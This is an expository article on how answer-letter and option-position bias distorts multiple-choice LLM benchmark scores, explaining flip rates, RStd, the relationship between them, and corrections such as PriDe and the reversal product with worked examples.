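# Telling Robustness to Answer-Format Bias from Real Reasoning Gains in Benchmarks

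## Answer-format bias and what a higher score can mean

Many benchmarks for large language models are fixed sets of multiple-choice questions, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. Besides the content of the options, the score depends on the letter in front of the right option, that option's place in the list, and the form in which the model has to answer. Together, these unwanted influences make up answer-format bias. Many methods reduce this bias, and some also raise scores, which leaves open whether the model has become better at the subject or only scores better on the test.

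A question from MMLU, a widely used benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, illustrates the problem. It asks which combination of the inputs S (set) and R (reset) is not allowed in an SR latch made of NOR gates, a small circuit that stores one bit. The options are (A) S=0, R=0; (B) S=0, R=1; (C) S=1, R=0; and (D) S=1, R=1. The right answer is D, because S=1 stores a one and R=1 stores a zero, and the latch can't store both at once.

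Suppose two models correctly pick D and each score a point. If we then swap the texts of A and D, so that "S=1, R=1" appears beside the letter A, a model that goes by content will switch to A. A model that stays on D will have chosen "S=0, R=0", the latch's ordinary resting state, even though the question and the four option texts haven't changed.

The effect can be large enough to reorder a ranking. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) moved every correct answer in MMLU to the same letter and scored the models again. Meta's llama-30B got 53.1% on the original test, 68.2% with all correct answers at A and 41.2% with all of them at D. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo was well ahead of llama-30B on the original test, at 67.2%, but fell behind it with all correct answers at A, at 65.3%.

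### How a benchmark turns output into a score

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The method of scoring multiple-choice questions that needs the least computation uses these probabilities directly. The prompt ends with "Answer:", and the scoring program records whichever of the letters A, B, C and D has the highest probability as the model's choice. This always yields a letter, even when the model would have refused or begun with an explanation if it had been left to write freely.

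The alternative is to let the model write a reply and use rules to find the letter in it. The program in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) checks the first character of the first non-empty line and, if that is not a valid letter, searches the lines from last to first for a letter standing alone. Such rules affect scores. For *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025) built a test from Chilean teacher exams. An early version of their program put small models at a disadvantage, so they changed it to accept replies such as "Answer: A" as well as a bare letter.

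The two methods can disagree about the same model. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared them on models trained to follow instructions and found that the first-token probabilities often did not match the written answer. They also showed more selection bias, a preference for certain letters or positions regardless of the option's content. *Look at the Text* (2024) found written answers more robust to changes in the prompt, except in one tested model, Mistral, whose first token usually matched its text. Some of the measured bias therefore comes from the scoring method, and switching methods can reduce it without changing the model.

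Another method doesn't use option letters. The program computes the probability the model assigns to each option's text as a continuation of the question, then selects the most probable option. In the version that *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) describes, the prompt leaves out the competing options. Raw probabilities favour short options because each additional token lowers the total, so scorers commonly divide the log probability by the option's length.

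### Letter or position

In the usual layout, A always comes first and D always comes last, so moving the options around cannot show whether a model responds to the letter or the position. When Lelièvre and colleagues moved the correct answer through all four positions, some models avoided the last option, but the test could not show whether the letter or the position was responsible. *PageRecall* (2026), a study of question answering over research literature, found the opposite tendency in a system that chose D on 22 of 50 questions, with the same ambiguity about the cause.

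Zheng and colleagues separated preference for a letter from preference for a position, using 20 models and three benchmarks: MMLU, the science exam ARC-Challenge, and CommonsenseQA, whose questions have five options. In one experiment, they shuffled the labels, so that a list might run B, D, A, C from top to bottom. Any letter could then appear in any position, so a preference for a position would no longer look like a preference for a letter. In the other, they listed the options without labels and had the model choose among the texts. Any remaining unevenness in its choices had to come from position.

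Zheng and colleagues measured the bias with RStd, the standard deviation of accuracy across the letters that hold the correct option. For gpt-3.5-turbo on MMLU, RStd was 5.5 points with normal labels, 5.1 with shuffled labels and 1.0 with none. Across all 20 models, removing the labels lowered RStd by 6.4 points on MMLU, 5.1 on ARC and 6.2 on CommonsenseQA. They concluded that the letters were a primary cause of the bias. Position accounted for the rest, which varied by model and benchmark. Without labels, RStd on MMLU fell from 17.4 to 2.6 for llama-13B but only from 8.5 to 7.0 for llama-30B. For llama-2-13B it rose from 7.5 to 9.6, though it fell on CommonsenseQA.

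For the open models, removing the labels also meant changing the scoring method, from choosing the most probable letter to choosing the option text with the highest length-adjusted probability. The fall in RStd therefore cannot be attributed to removing the labels alone. The result for gpt-3.5-turbo is easier to attribute to the labels, because that model wrote its answer in both conditions, giving a letter in one and the whole option in the other.

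Later work suggests that option letters are less central to the bias. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, showed models the answer options from a Ukrainian examination for judges without the questions, and varied the labels. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first option 9.2% of the time under Latin letters, 9.8% under Cyrillic letters and 9.0% under digits. If the model had been avoiding the letter A itself, the rate should have changed when the A was replaced. The labels did affect how often it chose the last option, which ranged from 31% to 48%, and Ovcharov calls the bias "positional first and token-dependent second". Models have less to go on here than in a normal test, so this does not overturn the finding about the models of 2023. But *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) also supports a role for position. When models write multiple-choice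 questions themselves, removing the letters shifts the correct answers towards the first position, so a preference for position can exist without letters.

How much of this effect persists in recent models depends on how they answer. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment of moving the correct answer on MMLU and measured the gap in scores between the best and worst positions. When models answered directly, the gap was 15.3 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B and 3.6 for GPT-5.2, but the large Qwen3-235B still had a gap of 12.1. When models were told to think step by step, no gap exceeded 5.1 points in English, but GPT-5.2 still had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese. Models that produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer were nearly free of the effect.

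### Five explanations of a rising score

Suppose someone applies a method that reduces answer-format bias, and the score rises from 60% to 66%. At least five things could have happened, and only one of them is an improvement in reasoning.

One possibility is *recovery*, in which the model already had the answer but the format hid it. Suppose that on the latch question a model gives A a probability of 0.40 and D 0.35, but it favours A on every question. Dividing these probabilities by the model's general preferences, 0.40 for A and 0.20 for D, gives 1 for A and 1.75 for D, so the answer changes to D. PriDe, the correction that Zheng and colleagues proposed, works this way. It mostly changed answers in which the model had little confidence, and the new answer was usually already among the model's top two. For llama-30B on MMLU, it changed about 12% of answers, of which 31% went from wrong to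 right and 25% from right to wrong.

The recovered score of 66% is a more accurate measure of what the model can do than the original 60%, so it is the better score for comparing models. But this kind of correction doesn't change the network, so the model reasons exactly as well as it did before.

*Stabilisation* means that answers change less with the order of the options, whether or not they are right. A question that a model gets right in three of four orderings earns 0.75 on average, and a majority vote over the four orderings raises that to 1. A question it gets right in only one ordering drops from 0.25 to 0 if the same wrong option wins the other three. The score rises when there are more questions of the first kind. Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, measured both effects for a method that asks each question with the options in a given order and in reverse, then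 combines the probabilities. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points, and the share of stable-wrong questions, those that get the same wrong option under every ordering tested, rose by 6.2. Such a gain may come from very few questions. In *PageRecall*, a vote over three orderings raised accuracy on the development questions from 0.854 to 0.902 by changing two answers. Stabilisation is not sharply distinct from recovery, since one could say that a model that finds the right option in three of four orderings already had the answer.

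*Format learning* means the model has learned to give answers in the form the test requires. Before training, a model answers the latch question with "both inputs at one", and the program finds no letter; after training, it writes "D" and gets the point. In the experiment with removed labels, llama-30B scored 52.6% on CommonsenseQA without worked examples and 76.5% with five in the prompt. In the ordinary lettered format, the same examples raised its score only from 66.0% to 73.6%. Five solved questions are very unlikely to have taught it enough common sense to gain 24 points. More likely, they showed it what an answer without a letter looks like. Worked examples can also teach the wrong thing. *ABCD* (2026) tested models on random words with a randomly chosen "correct" option, and some exceeded 95% by following the pattern of correct answers in the worked examples.

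*Option exploitation* is the use of hints in the options instead of solving the question. One item in Ovcharov's test asks what a child under 14 may do without a guardian, and two of the options are "perform minor everyday transactions" and "perform various everyday transactions". Only the wording with "minor" is legal language, so a model familiar with the civil code can spot it without seeing the question. With the questions hidden, GPT-5.6 chose correctly on 51.5% of items, where chance is 25%, even though Ovcharov had already filtered out items that another model could guess. Reordering the options doesn't remove these hints. A model that stops attending to the option letters may even rely more on the hints, because the wording is still there.

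The remaining possibility is a *reasoning gain*, where the model solves questions it could not solve before, and does so in other formats and on new questions. Before the gain, it gets the latch question wrong in every ordering of the options and also when asked without options. Afterwards, it gets the question right and can also identify the forbidden inputs for the standard latch made of NAND gates, where both inputs are zero instead. A model that had only memorised "S=1, R=1" would get the NAND question wrong.

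Format learning and option exploitation are forms of metric overfitting, meaning that they raise a score without improving the ability it is meant to measure. Recovery is not overfitting, because it makes the score reflect that ability more accurately.

### Why one test cannot settle it

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A rise of six points might consist of three points of recovery, two of format learning and one of reasoning, and a single training run can easily produce all three. Asking a model to reason step by step may both reduce the influence of the answer letters and give the model room to work out the latch problem.

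A drop in bias also doesn't show why a score rose, because a real improvement lowers bias too. Ok and colleagues compared 41 models on 12 benchmarks and found that the flip rate, the share of questions on which the chosen option changes with the order, falls steeply as accuracy rises (a rank correlation of −0.95). Either a reasoning gain or a vote over orderings would therefore lower the flip rate and raise the score. Scores can also change when there is little position bias. In tests by Li and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4 scored lower on MMLU with its thinking mode on than with it off, although its accuracy hardly varied with position in either mode.

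Each part of the definition of a reasoning gain is meant to exclude a rival explanation. "Could not solve before" has to mean more than choosing the wrong letter in the published ordering. If the model already found the right option in some orderings, or gave the right answer in free response (without seeing any options), then recovery or stabilisation is the simpler explanation. Testing in other formats guards against format learning and removes the hints in the options, while testing on new questions guards against memorised answers.

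No single result meets all of these demands. A gain in free response could come from memorised facts, and a gain on new questions in the old format could come from better use of the answer options. No score directly measures comprehension, in the sense of understanding why a latch cannot have both inputs on. Researchers have to infer it from several tests that have different weaknesses, and the strength of that inference depends on how well the tests rule out other explanations.

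## Measuring how far answers depend on labels and order

To measure how much a model's answers depend on option order, testers have to ask each question more than once, with the options in different orders. Four options can be arranged in 24 orders and ten options in more than three million, so testers often use only the cyclic orderings. They start from the published order and repeatedly move the last option to the top until each option has appeared beside each letter once. This takes as many orderings as the question has options.

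Ok and colleagues give an example from ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, answered A to "Which type of energy does a radiator give off?" in all four cyclic orderings of the answer options.

| Ordering | A | B | C | D | Letter given | Option chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (published) | heat | light | solar | electrical | A | heat |
| 2 | electrical | heat | light | solar | A | electrical |
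| 3 | solar | electrical | heat | light | A | solar |
| 4 | light | solar | electrical | heat | A | light |

The model earned a point in the published ordering but not in the other three. In those three, it still gave "heat" probabilities of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32, and nearly all the rest went to the option labeled A. The probabilities did distinguish "heat" from the wrong options, but the preference for A outweighed the difference.

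The flip rate is based on the text of the chosen option, so this question counts as a flip even though the letter never changed. If the model had always chosen "heat", it would have answered A, B, C and D in turn, and the question would count as stable. The question would also count as stable if the model had chosen "solar" every time, but it would be classed as stable-wrong.

Testing only four orderings misses some flips. When Ok and colleagues ran eight models through all 24, the average flip rate rose from 37.7% to 47.2%. The two versions ranked the results almost identically, so four orderings are enough for comparing models. They are less reliable for judging a single question. About one in ten questions that were stable under the cyclic orderings flipped under another balanced set of four (one that pairs every option with every letter equally often).

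### Why only flips make the letters uneven

A common measure of selection bias is the standard deviation of the letters' shares of a model's answers, pooled across all orderings. With four options, it is zero if each letter gets a quarter of the answers, and it grows as answers concentrate on some letters. Ok and colleagues prove that under balanced orderings this standard deviation equals the flip rate multiplied by the positional skew.

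The proof starts with questions that don't flip, meaning the model chooses the same answer in all four orderings. If that answer is "heat", the model chooses each letter once, because "heat" appears once in each position. The same holds for any other answer, right or wrong, so these questions add equally to every letter's count. Any unevenness must come from the questions that flip.

Let F be the flip rate and let g be a letter's share of the answers to the flipping questions alone. The stable questions make up 1 − F of the test and give each letter a quarter of their answers, so:

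letter's share of all answers = (1 − F) × ¼ + F × g

Subtracting a quarter from both sides gives:

letter's share of all answers − ¼ = F × (g − ¼)

Each letter's distance from an even share is thus F times its distance among the flipping questions. A standard deviation is built from such distances, and multiplying them all by F multiplies it by F as well. The positional skew is the standard deviation of g over the letters, which gives the result:

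spread of all letter shares = flip rate × positional skew

Very different models can have the same spread because the spread is a product. Suppose two models each answer 100 four-option questions in all four cyclic orderings, giving 400 answers per model.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that flip | 40 | 10 |
| Answers to stable questions, on each letter | 60 | 90 |
| Answers to flipping questions, on A / B / C / D | 48 / 40 / 40 / 32 | 18 / 10 / 10 / 2 |
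| All answers, on A / B / C / D | 108 / 100 / 100 / 92 | 108 / 100 / 100 / 92 |
| Flip rate | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Letter shares among flipping questions | 0.30 / 0.25 / 0.25 / 0.20 | 0.45 / 0.25 / 0.25 / 0.05 |
| Positional skew | 0.035 | 0.141 |
| Spread of all letter shares | 0.014 | 0.014 |

The two models have identical counts for each letter. Model X changes its answer on 40% of the questions, with a slight lean towards A. Model Y changes its answer on only 10%, but nearly half of its answers to those questions are A. The two look equally biased from the letter counts alone, but a correction that suits one may do little for the other.

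Real models show this too. Ok and colleagues found nearly the same spread for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on PIQA, a two-option test of physical common sense, and for the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B on the logic test LogiQA, although one had the higher flip rate and the other the greater skew. They also compared models before and after the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. In 30% of these comparisons, the spread and the flip rate moved in opposite directions. The figure was 16% when they kept only comparisons in which both changes were larger than sampling noise would explain. The trained versions usually flipped less, but their remaining flips were sometimes so skewed towards certain letters that the spread increased.

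Flips can also cancel out and barely change the total. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) used a social bias test with three options per question, including "unknown", which counts as abstaining. Using one fixed ordering instead of all three rotations changed the overall abstention rate by only 0.21 percentage points, but the model switched between answering and abstaining on 7.8% of the questions when only the order changed.

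The equation requires balanced orderings. If a tester used only the published order and C was the correct answer more often than any other option, a perfect model would choose C most often without being biased. When Ok and colleagues drew four random orderings for each question, the two sides of the equation typically differed by about 16%.

### How RStd splits

RStd asks something slightly different from the letter counts: how much does accuracy depend on which letter holds the correct option? Under cyclic orderings, it also contains the flip rate. Each question appears once with its correct option at A, once at B and so on. A stable-correct question earns a point every time and a stable-wrong question never does, so neither can make one letter look easier than another:

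accuracy with the correct option at a letter = stable-correct share + flip rate × accuracy on the flipping questions at that letter

The stable-correct share is the same for every letter, so it does not affect the standard deviation. RStd therefore equals the flip rate times the standard deviation, across letters, of accuracy on the flipping questions.

Suppose that 45 of Model X's 60 stable questions are stable-correct and 15 are stable-wrong. Among its 40 flipping questions, it gets 24 right when the correct option is at A, 20 at B, 20 at C and 16 at D. Its accuracy over all 100 questions is then 69%, 65%, 65% and 61% at the four letters, and RStd is 2.8 points. This equals the flip rate of 0.40 times 7.1 points, the standard deviation of its accuracy on the flipping questions alone (60%, 50%, 50% and 40%).

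RStd and the letter spread usually agree, but they can differ when a model alternates between two wrong options on a question. The question then counts as a flip and can make the letter counts more uneven, but it doesn't affect RStd because the answer is wrong wherever the correct option is placed. RStd also requires an answer key, while the flip rate and the positional skew don't.

The factoring doesn't apply to the original RStd, which Zheng and colleagues computed from a single ordering. With only one ordering, the questions whose correct answer is at A are different questions from those whose correct answer is at D, and one group may be harder.

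### Why accurate models flip less

In Ok and colleagues' results, higher accuracy was closely associated with fewer flips (rank correlation −0.95). The correlation between accuracy and positional skew was only −0.33.

The skew followed the model's preference for certain letters instead. Ok and colleagues estimated each model's preference by averaging the probability it gave each letter on 5% of the questions, then measured the skew on the other 95%. The skew was larger when the preference was more uneven, with a rank correlation of 0.75 that barely changed when they accounted for accuracy. Answers to flipping questions also leaned towards the letters the model favoured in general. Cyclic orderings can't show whether this preference is for the letter or the position.

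Some of the correlation between flip rate and accuracy is arithmetic, so a model that flips less isn't necessarily more able. A question that flips gets at least two different answers across the orderings, and at most one of them is correct, so each flipping question produces at least one wrong answer. If each question has K options and is asked in K orderings, and accuracy over all orderings is A, the average number of wrong answers per question is K(1 − A), and the flip rate can't be higher than that. With four options, this cap is 40% at 90% accuracy and 8% at 98%.

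The cap doesn't fully explain the correlation when there are four options. It has no effect there when accuracy is 75% or lower, and among results in that range the correlation was still −0.88. With two options, the cap could account for the whole correlation. Ok and colleagues also compared each model's flip rate on one benchmark with its accuracy on five others, where no shared answers could link the two numbers, and found a correlation of −0.89. Better models do flip less, at least among the open models in this sample.

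Uncertainty seems to be part of the reason. Flips were concentrated on questions where the probability gap between the model's top two options was small. In a random pair of one flipping and one stable question, the flipping question has the smaller gap about 85% of the time. The gap also predicted flips, though less well, among questions that a model got wrong in every ordering, so it doesn't just measure whether the answer is right. Whether the uncertainty causes the flips remains untested.

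A low flip rate still doesn't prove ability, because a stable-wrong answer doesn't flip either. Model Y in the example has 90 stable questions. Its accuracy can be as high as 97.5% if all of them are stable-correct, but no higher than 7.5% if all of them are stable-wrong, and its flip rate is 10% either way. A correlation across models is also weak evidence about what happens when someone changes one model or the way it answers, because a method can lower the flip rate by making the model more certain of a wrong option.

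A model's handling of the answer letters can go wrong even when its answers flip about as often as expected for its accuracy, as happened in a deliberately damaged model. In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan, L and Misri (2026) rounded the weights of two small Qwen3 models to fewer bits, which saves memory but harms the model if taken too far. At four bits, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 49.4% to 35.1%. They calculated how often answers would change in a model of that accuracy whose errors fell independently and evenly on the wrong options. The damaged model changed its answers slightly less often than this, so the lost accuracy was enough to explain the additional flips.

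The calculation couldn't explain which letters the model chose. Khan and colleagues measured how unevenly the model's answers were spread across the letters, on a scale from 0 to 0.75, where 0.75 means every answer is the same letter. Unevenness rose from 0.15 before rounding to 0.53 after, while the calculation predicted 0.06. This measure pools all answers, so it too is a product of how many questions flip and how strongly those questions lean toward particular letters. The share of questions with any change was 77% before rounding and 93% after. Dividing unevenness by that share gives a lean of about 0.19 before and 0.57 after, so most of the increase came from the lean. Random noise of the same strength produced an unevenness of 0.15 in one run and 0.37 in another, so the cause may be the particular damage to the model rather than rounding itself.

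### When accuracy, flips and RStd move separately

Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, tested whether lower sensitivity to option order goes with higher accuracy. GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B each answered 1,140 MMLU questions (20 per subject) and all 1,172 ARC-Challenge test questions. In the direct condition, the model replied with only a letter. In the reasoning condition, it wrote a few steps before giving the letter. In two-stage prompting, it first answered in its own words without seeing the options, then received that answer with the options and picked the closest match.

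Hanna and Feng measured flips and RStd over the cyclic orderings and estimated 95% intervals by resampling the questions 10,000 times. The table shows four of their MMLU results as percentage-point changes from direct answering.

| Model and method | Accuracy | Flip rate | RStd |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning | +7.3 (5.3 to 9.3) | −7.2 (−9.7 to −4.7) | −1.4 (−2.2 to −0.5) |
| GPT-4.1 mini, two-stage | −0.3 (−2.4 to 1.8) | −7.6 (−10.1 to −5.2) | −1.6 (−2.3 to −0.7) |
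| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | +6.5 (3.5 to 9.5) | −1.5 (−4.6 to 1.6) | −4.8 (−5.8 to −3.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two-stage | +0.3 (−2.8 to 3.3) | −5.3 (−8.5 to −2.1) | +3.3 (1.9 to 4.6) |

Reasoning helped GPT-4.1 mini on all three measures. Two-stage prompting lowered its flip rate by about as much, from 20.3% to 12.6%, but did not significantly change its accuracy, as 73 questions went from right to wrong and 70 from wrong to right. A lower flip rate alone is therefore not evidence of better reasoning, since both methods reduced it by similar amounts but only reasoning produced more correct answers.

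The two-stage result could also be due to less random variation. The free answer can't depend on option order, so Hanna and Feng generated it once and repeated only the matching step for each ordering. Direct answering produced a whole new answer each time, which gave it more chances to vary at random. On ARC-Challenge, two-stage prompting barely changed GPT-4.1 mini's flip rate (−0.2 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.5).

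With reasoning, Llama's accuracy rose from 59.1% to 65.6% and its RStd fell from 5.56 to 0.81, but its flip rate only fell from 54.7% to 53.3%. Dividing RStd by the flip rate gives the standard deviation of accuracy across letters among the questions that flipped, which fell from about 10 points to 1.5. The model still gave different answers to more than half of the questions, but it was about equally likely to be right wherever the correct option appeared. Measuring only RStd would therefore suggest that reasoning had nearly eliminated the order sensitivity.

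Two-stage prompting had the opposite effect on Llama, reducing flips but making accuracy more uneven. This comparison is less reliable because Hanna and Feng ran the two conditions through different routes at the same hosting company and couldn't confirm that both served equivalent versions of the model. Their results for Qwen on ARC-Challenge don't have this problem and were also mixed. Reasoning raised accuracy by 1.5 points (0.1 to 3.1) but also raised RStd by 1.2 (0.4 to 1.9), with no clear change in flips.

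Reasoning raised Claude Haiku's MMLU score from 84.5% to 86.8%, but the gain came mostly from differences in answer format. When the model answered directly, the scoring program found no usable answer for 35 questions and marked them wrong, compared with six when it used reasoning. Among the replies the program could score, accuracy was 87.15% without reasoning and 87.21% with it.

All these flip rates may include some randomness, because companies that host models don't guarantee the same answer to the same prompt, even at the setting that should remove random choice. Ok and colleagues checked this with three OpenAI models by comparing two calls with the same ordering against two calls with different orderings. GPT-6.1 Sol changed 1.7% of its answers when the prompt stayed the same and 1.6% when the order changed. The figures were 6.2% and 6.7% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and 16.8% and 21.0% for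 GPT-6 Luna. Only Luna's difference was larger than chance would explain. Hanna and Feng repeated some of their prompts, for only 100 questions per benchmark. Without a repeated prompt for comparison, a flip rate is an upper limit on how many answers changed because of the order.

### Options that refer to other options

Reordering the options changes the meaning of some questions. "All of the above" makes sense as the last option but refers to nothing when it is listed first. A model that then stops choosing it may be reading the new list correctly, but the program still counts the changed answer as a flip.

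Such options can also make a model look biased without any reordering, because test authors nearly always put them last. In Hanna and Feng's MMLU sample, 78 questions had such an option. It was the correct answer to 41 of them, and in 37 of those it was option D. Questions whose correct answer is D are therefore a different mix from the rest.

One of Hanna and Feng's methods shows that RStd over the published ordering can be misleading. They presented each option separately, without a letter or the other options, and asked the model to rate from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. The highest-rated option became the answer. The model never saw an order, so it couldn't prefer a position. RStd over the published ordering was still 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 mini, more than the 2.0 points for direct answering over all rotations.

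The method works poorly for "all of the above", because a model can't judge that option without seeing the others. On the 78 questions with this option, GPT-4.1 mini scored 53.8% with separate ratings and 75.6% with direct answering. These failures were concentrated at D, where accuracy was 77.4%, compared with 83.5% to 86.6% at the other letters. Excluding the 41 questions whose correct answer referred to other options raised accuracy at D to 82.6%.

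Rotating the options puts each question's correct option at every letter, which fixes the uneven mix of questions. But "all of the above" still makes no sense when it lands at the top of the list. Keeping that option last would preserve its meaning but unbalance the orderings, so the equations for the letter spread and RStd would no longer hold exactly. The simplest remedy is to report the results with and without these questions.

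### Scores too high or too low to show bias

Shuffling the answer options reveals a model's preference for certain letters only if its answers change, and a model that gets almost everything right changes few answers. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models on 77 questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, with the options in their published order and in a shuffled order. GPT-5 scored 98.7% with the published order and 97.4% with the shuffled one, a difference of one question. According to the paper, no model showed a significant effect, but the small sample limits what the test could find.

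The paper's statistical test considers only questions that were right in one order and wrong in the other. Even if all the changes go in the same direction, it takes at least six to pass the usual threshold of 0.05, since five give a p-value of 0.06 and six give 0.03. GPT-5's accuracy would have had to fall from 98.7% to about 91% for the drop to be statistically significant.

On the paper's larger set of 1,037 questions, shuffling changed the result on 0.5% to 6.2% of questions for the leading models and on 25% to 30% for small models. Among the small models, about as many questions went from right to wrong as from wrong to right, which the paper attributes to random variation rather than position. This balance is weak evidence against a position effect, because if a model favours A, shuffling moves some correct answers to A and others away from it, and the gains and losses roughly cancel.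 The distribution of letters the models chose is more informative, and the paper reports no significant unevenness in it.

The precision of a skew estimate depends on the number of flips rather than the length of the test, so adding questions helps only up to a point. GPT-6.1 Sol's answers changed on 3.6% of the 535 MMLU questions that Ok and colleagues used, so their estimate of its skew rests on about 19 questions. They detected no skew, but they could easily have missed a real preference. GPT-6 Luna's result is more informative, because its answers changed on 34% of the questions and still spread almost evenly over the letters.

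The same limit affects any method that raises already high scores. If accuracy rises from 90% to 98%, the flip cap falls from 40% to 8%, so a model that flipped on a fifth of the questions must flip less, whatever caused the gain. Harder questions keep the cap higher, which makes it easier to see whether the preference itself has changed.

Questions can also be too hard. When Khan and colleagues rounded the smaller Qwen model to three bits, its accuracy fell to 25.4%, about what guessing would give. They counted flips by comparing pairs of orderings, and the model chose a different option in 75% of the pairs. Random guessing would produce that figure, but so would answering A every time, because a different option is at A in three out of four pairs. The unevenness of the model's letter choices was 0.62 out of a possible 0.75, so it was mostly repeating one letter.

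## What corrections at answering time do to accuracy

Warning a model about shuffled options does little to stop it favouring certain letters. When Zheng and colleagues added such a warning to gpt-3.5-turbo's instructions, its RStd on MMLU rose from 5.5 to 6.1 points and its accuracy fell from 67.2% to 66.3%. More effective methods adjust the probabilities the model gives to the letters. Ok and colleagues compared two of these, PriDe and the reversal product, on the same models and questions. Both reduced the bias by about the same amount but had very different effects on accuracy.

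### Dividing out the letter preference

As a prior correction, PriDe needs an estimate of the model's letter preferences. It makes this estimate from a small sample of the test questions, typically 5%, without an answer key. For each question in the sample, the tester runs all K cyclic orderings and takes the geometric mean of each letter's probabilities:

preference for a letter ∝ (P₁ × P₂ × … × P_K)^(1/K)

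P₁ is the letter's probability in the first ordering, P₂ in the second, and so on. The sign ∝ means that we rescale the results to add up to 1. Over the K orderings, each option appears beside each letter once. If the model's probabilities are the product of a letter preference and a judgement of the content, the content contributes the same factor to every letter, so it cancels when we rescale.

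PriDe averages these preferences over the sample and applies the average to all the other questions, which need only one ordering each:

corrected probability of an option ∝ probability of its letter ÷ average preference for that letter

Suppose a question has two options, "heat" and "light". With "heat" at A, the model gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. With "light" at A, it gives A 0.8 and B 0.2, so it picks A both times. The geometric mean of each letter's two probabilities is √(0.9 × 0.8) = 0.849 for A and √(0.1 × 0.2) = 0.141 for B, which rescale to 0.857 and 0.143. Dividing each option's probability by its letter's rescaled mean gives 1.05 for "heat" and 0.70 for "light" in the first ordering, and 1.40 for "heat" and 0.93 for "light" in the second. Both pairs rescale to 60% "heat" and 40% "light", so the order no longer affects the result.

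The correction is exact here because it uses the model's preference for A on this question. Other questions are corrected with the average preference, which may not match the model's preference on each one. If the average preference for A is 0.857, the answer switches to B whenever A has a probability below 0.857. Switching helps if the model favors A as strongly as usual, but hurts if the model gave A a probability of 0.8 because of A's content.

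PriDe is cheap. With four options and a 5% sample, the whole test takes about 1.15 times as many queries as a normal run.

### Multiplying an order with its reverse

The reversal product is a form of aggregation. It asks each question twice, the second time with the options in reverse order, and picks the option with the highest score:

score of an option = its probability in the given order × its probability in the reversed order

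Suppose the options in the radiator question are in the order electrical, heat, light, solar. On content alone, the model would give "heat" three times the weight of any other option, but it gives whichever option is at A four times its normal weight. The weights are 4, 3, 1 and 1, or probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.11 and 0.11, so the model picks "electrical". In the reversed order, "solar" is at A with 0.44 and "heat" is at C with 0.33. Multiplying each option's two probabilities gives 0.11 for "heat", 0.05 for "electrical" and "solar", and 0.01 for "light", so "heat" wins although it came second in both orders.

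Reversing the order of the options does not cancel every preference. With four options, it swaps A with D and B with C, so each option is affected by either the preferences for A and D or those for B and C. The preferences cancel only if the product of those for A and D equals the product of those for B and C.

| Preference | Weights on A / B / C / D | Option at A or D | Option at B or C | Result |
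|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady decline from A to D | 8 / 4 / 2 / 1 | 8 × 1 = 8 | 4 × 2 = 8 | Cancels |
| Alternating letters | 2 / 1 / 2 / 1 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 1 × 2 = 2 | Cancels |
| Outer letters | 2 / 1 / 1 / 2 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 × 1 = 1 | Survives |
| A alone | 4 / 1 / 1 / 1 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 1 × 1 = 1 | Survives in part |

In the radiator example, the surviving part was too weak to change the answer. If the model had weighted A tenfold, "electrical" and "solar" would each have scored 10 and "heat" only 9.

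Ok and colleagues tested this by adding preferences of known shapes to the models' scores on MMLU. Declining and alternating preferences changed none of the product's answers, while a preference for the outer letters remained almost in full. PriDe largely removed every shape they tried. The models' own preferences were mixtures of shapes, and on four-option tests about half of a typical preference (measured by its standard deviation) was of the kind that the product leaves in place.

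### The same reduction in bias, but different scores

For the main comparison, Ok and colleagues used the benchmarks with four or ten options. They estimated the letter preferences on 5% of the questions and measured the effects on the rest.

| | No correction | PriDe | Reversal product | PriDe, then product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy (points) | – | +0.5 | +2.8 | +2.9 |
| Change in stable-wrong share (points) | – | +0.3 | +6.2 | +6.6 |
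| Questions that stopped flipping | – | 3.5% | 15.9% | 16.7% |
| Questions that started flipping | – | 2.7% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Accuracy range by correct letter (points) | 16.7 | 9.6 | 8.2 | 5.3 |
| Rank reversals | 15.4% | 15.4% | 10.6% | 10.6% |

The accuracy range is the difference between a model's accuracy when every correct answer is placed at its best letter and its accuracy when every correct answer is placed at its worst. Rank reversals are the share of model pairs in which the higher-scoring model changes with the order of the options.

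PriDe and the product did about equally well on the accuracy range, and both lowered RStd from 6.4 to 3.6 points. But PriDe hardly changed how many questions flipped. It mainly reduced the positional skew. Before any correction, 34.9% of the answers to flipping questions fell on the letter the model chose most often. PriDe cut this share to 22.8%, and the product cut it to 26.4%.

Changing the order of the answer options can change how two models rank on a benchmark only if it changes which questions they get right. With PriDe, about as many questions switch between right and wrong as before, so the ranking still depends on the order just as often.

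The last column also shows that bias can fall with little effect on accuracy. Applying PriDe before the product narrowed the accuracy range by another 3 points but raised accuracy by only 0.1.

### Where the extra points come from

PriDe's small gain appears to be a recovery of accuracy lost to letter preferences. In a control, Ok and colleagues divided by the same preferences but assigned them to the wrong letters. This lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, while the correct assignment raised it by 0.5 (both averages include two-option tests). The gain therefore depends on undoing each model's particular preference.

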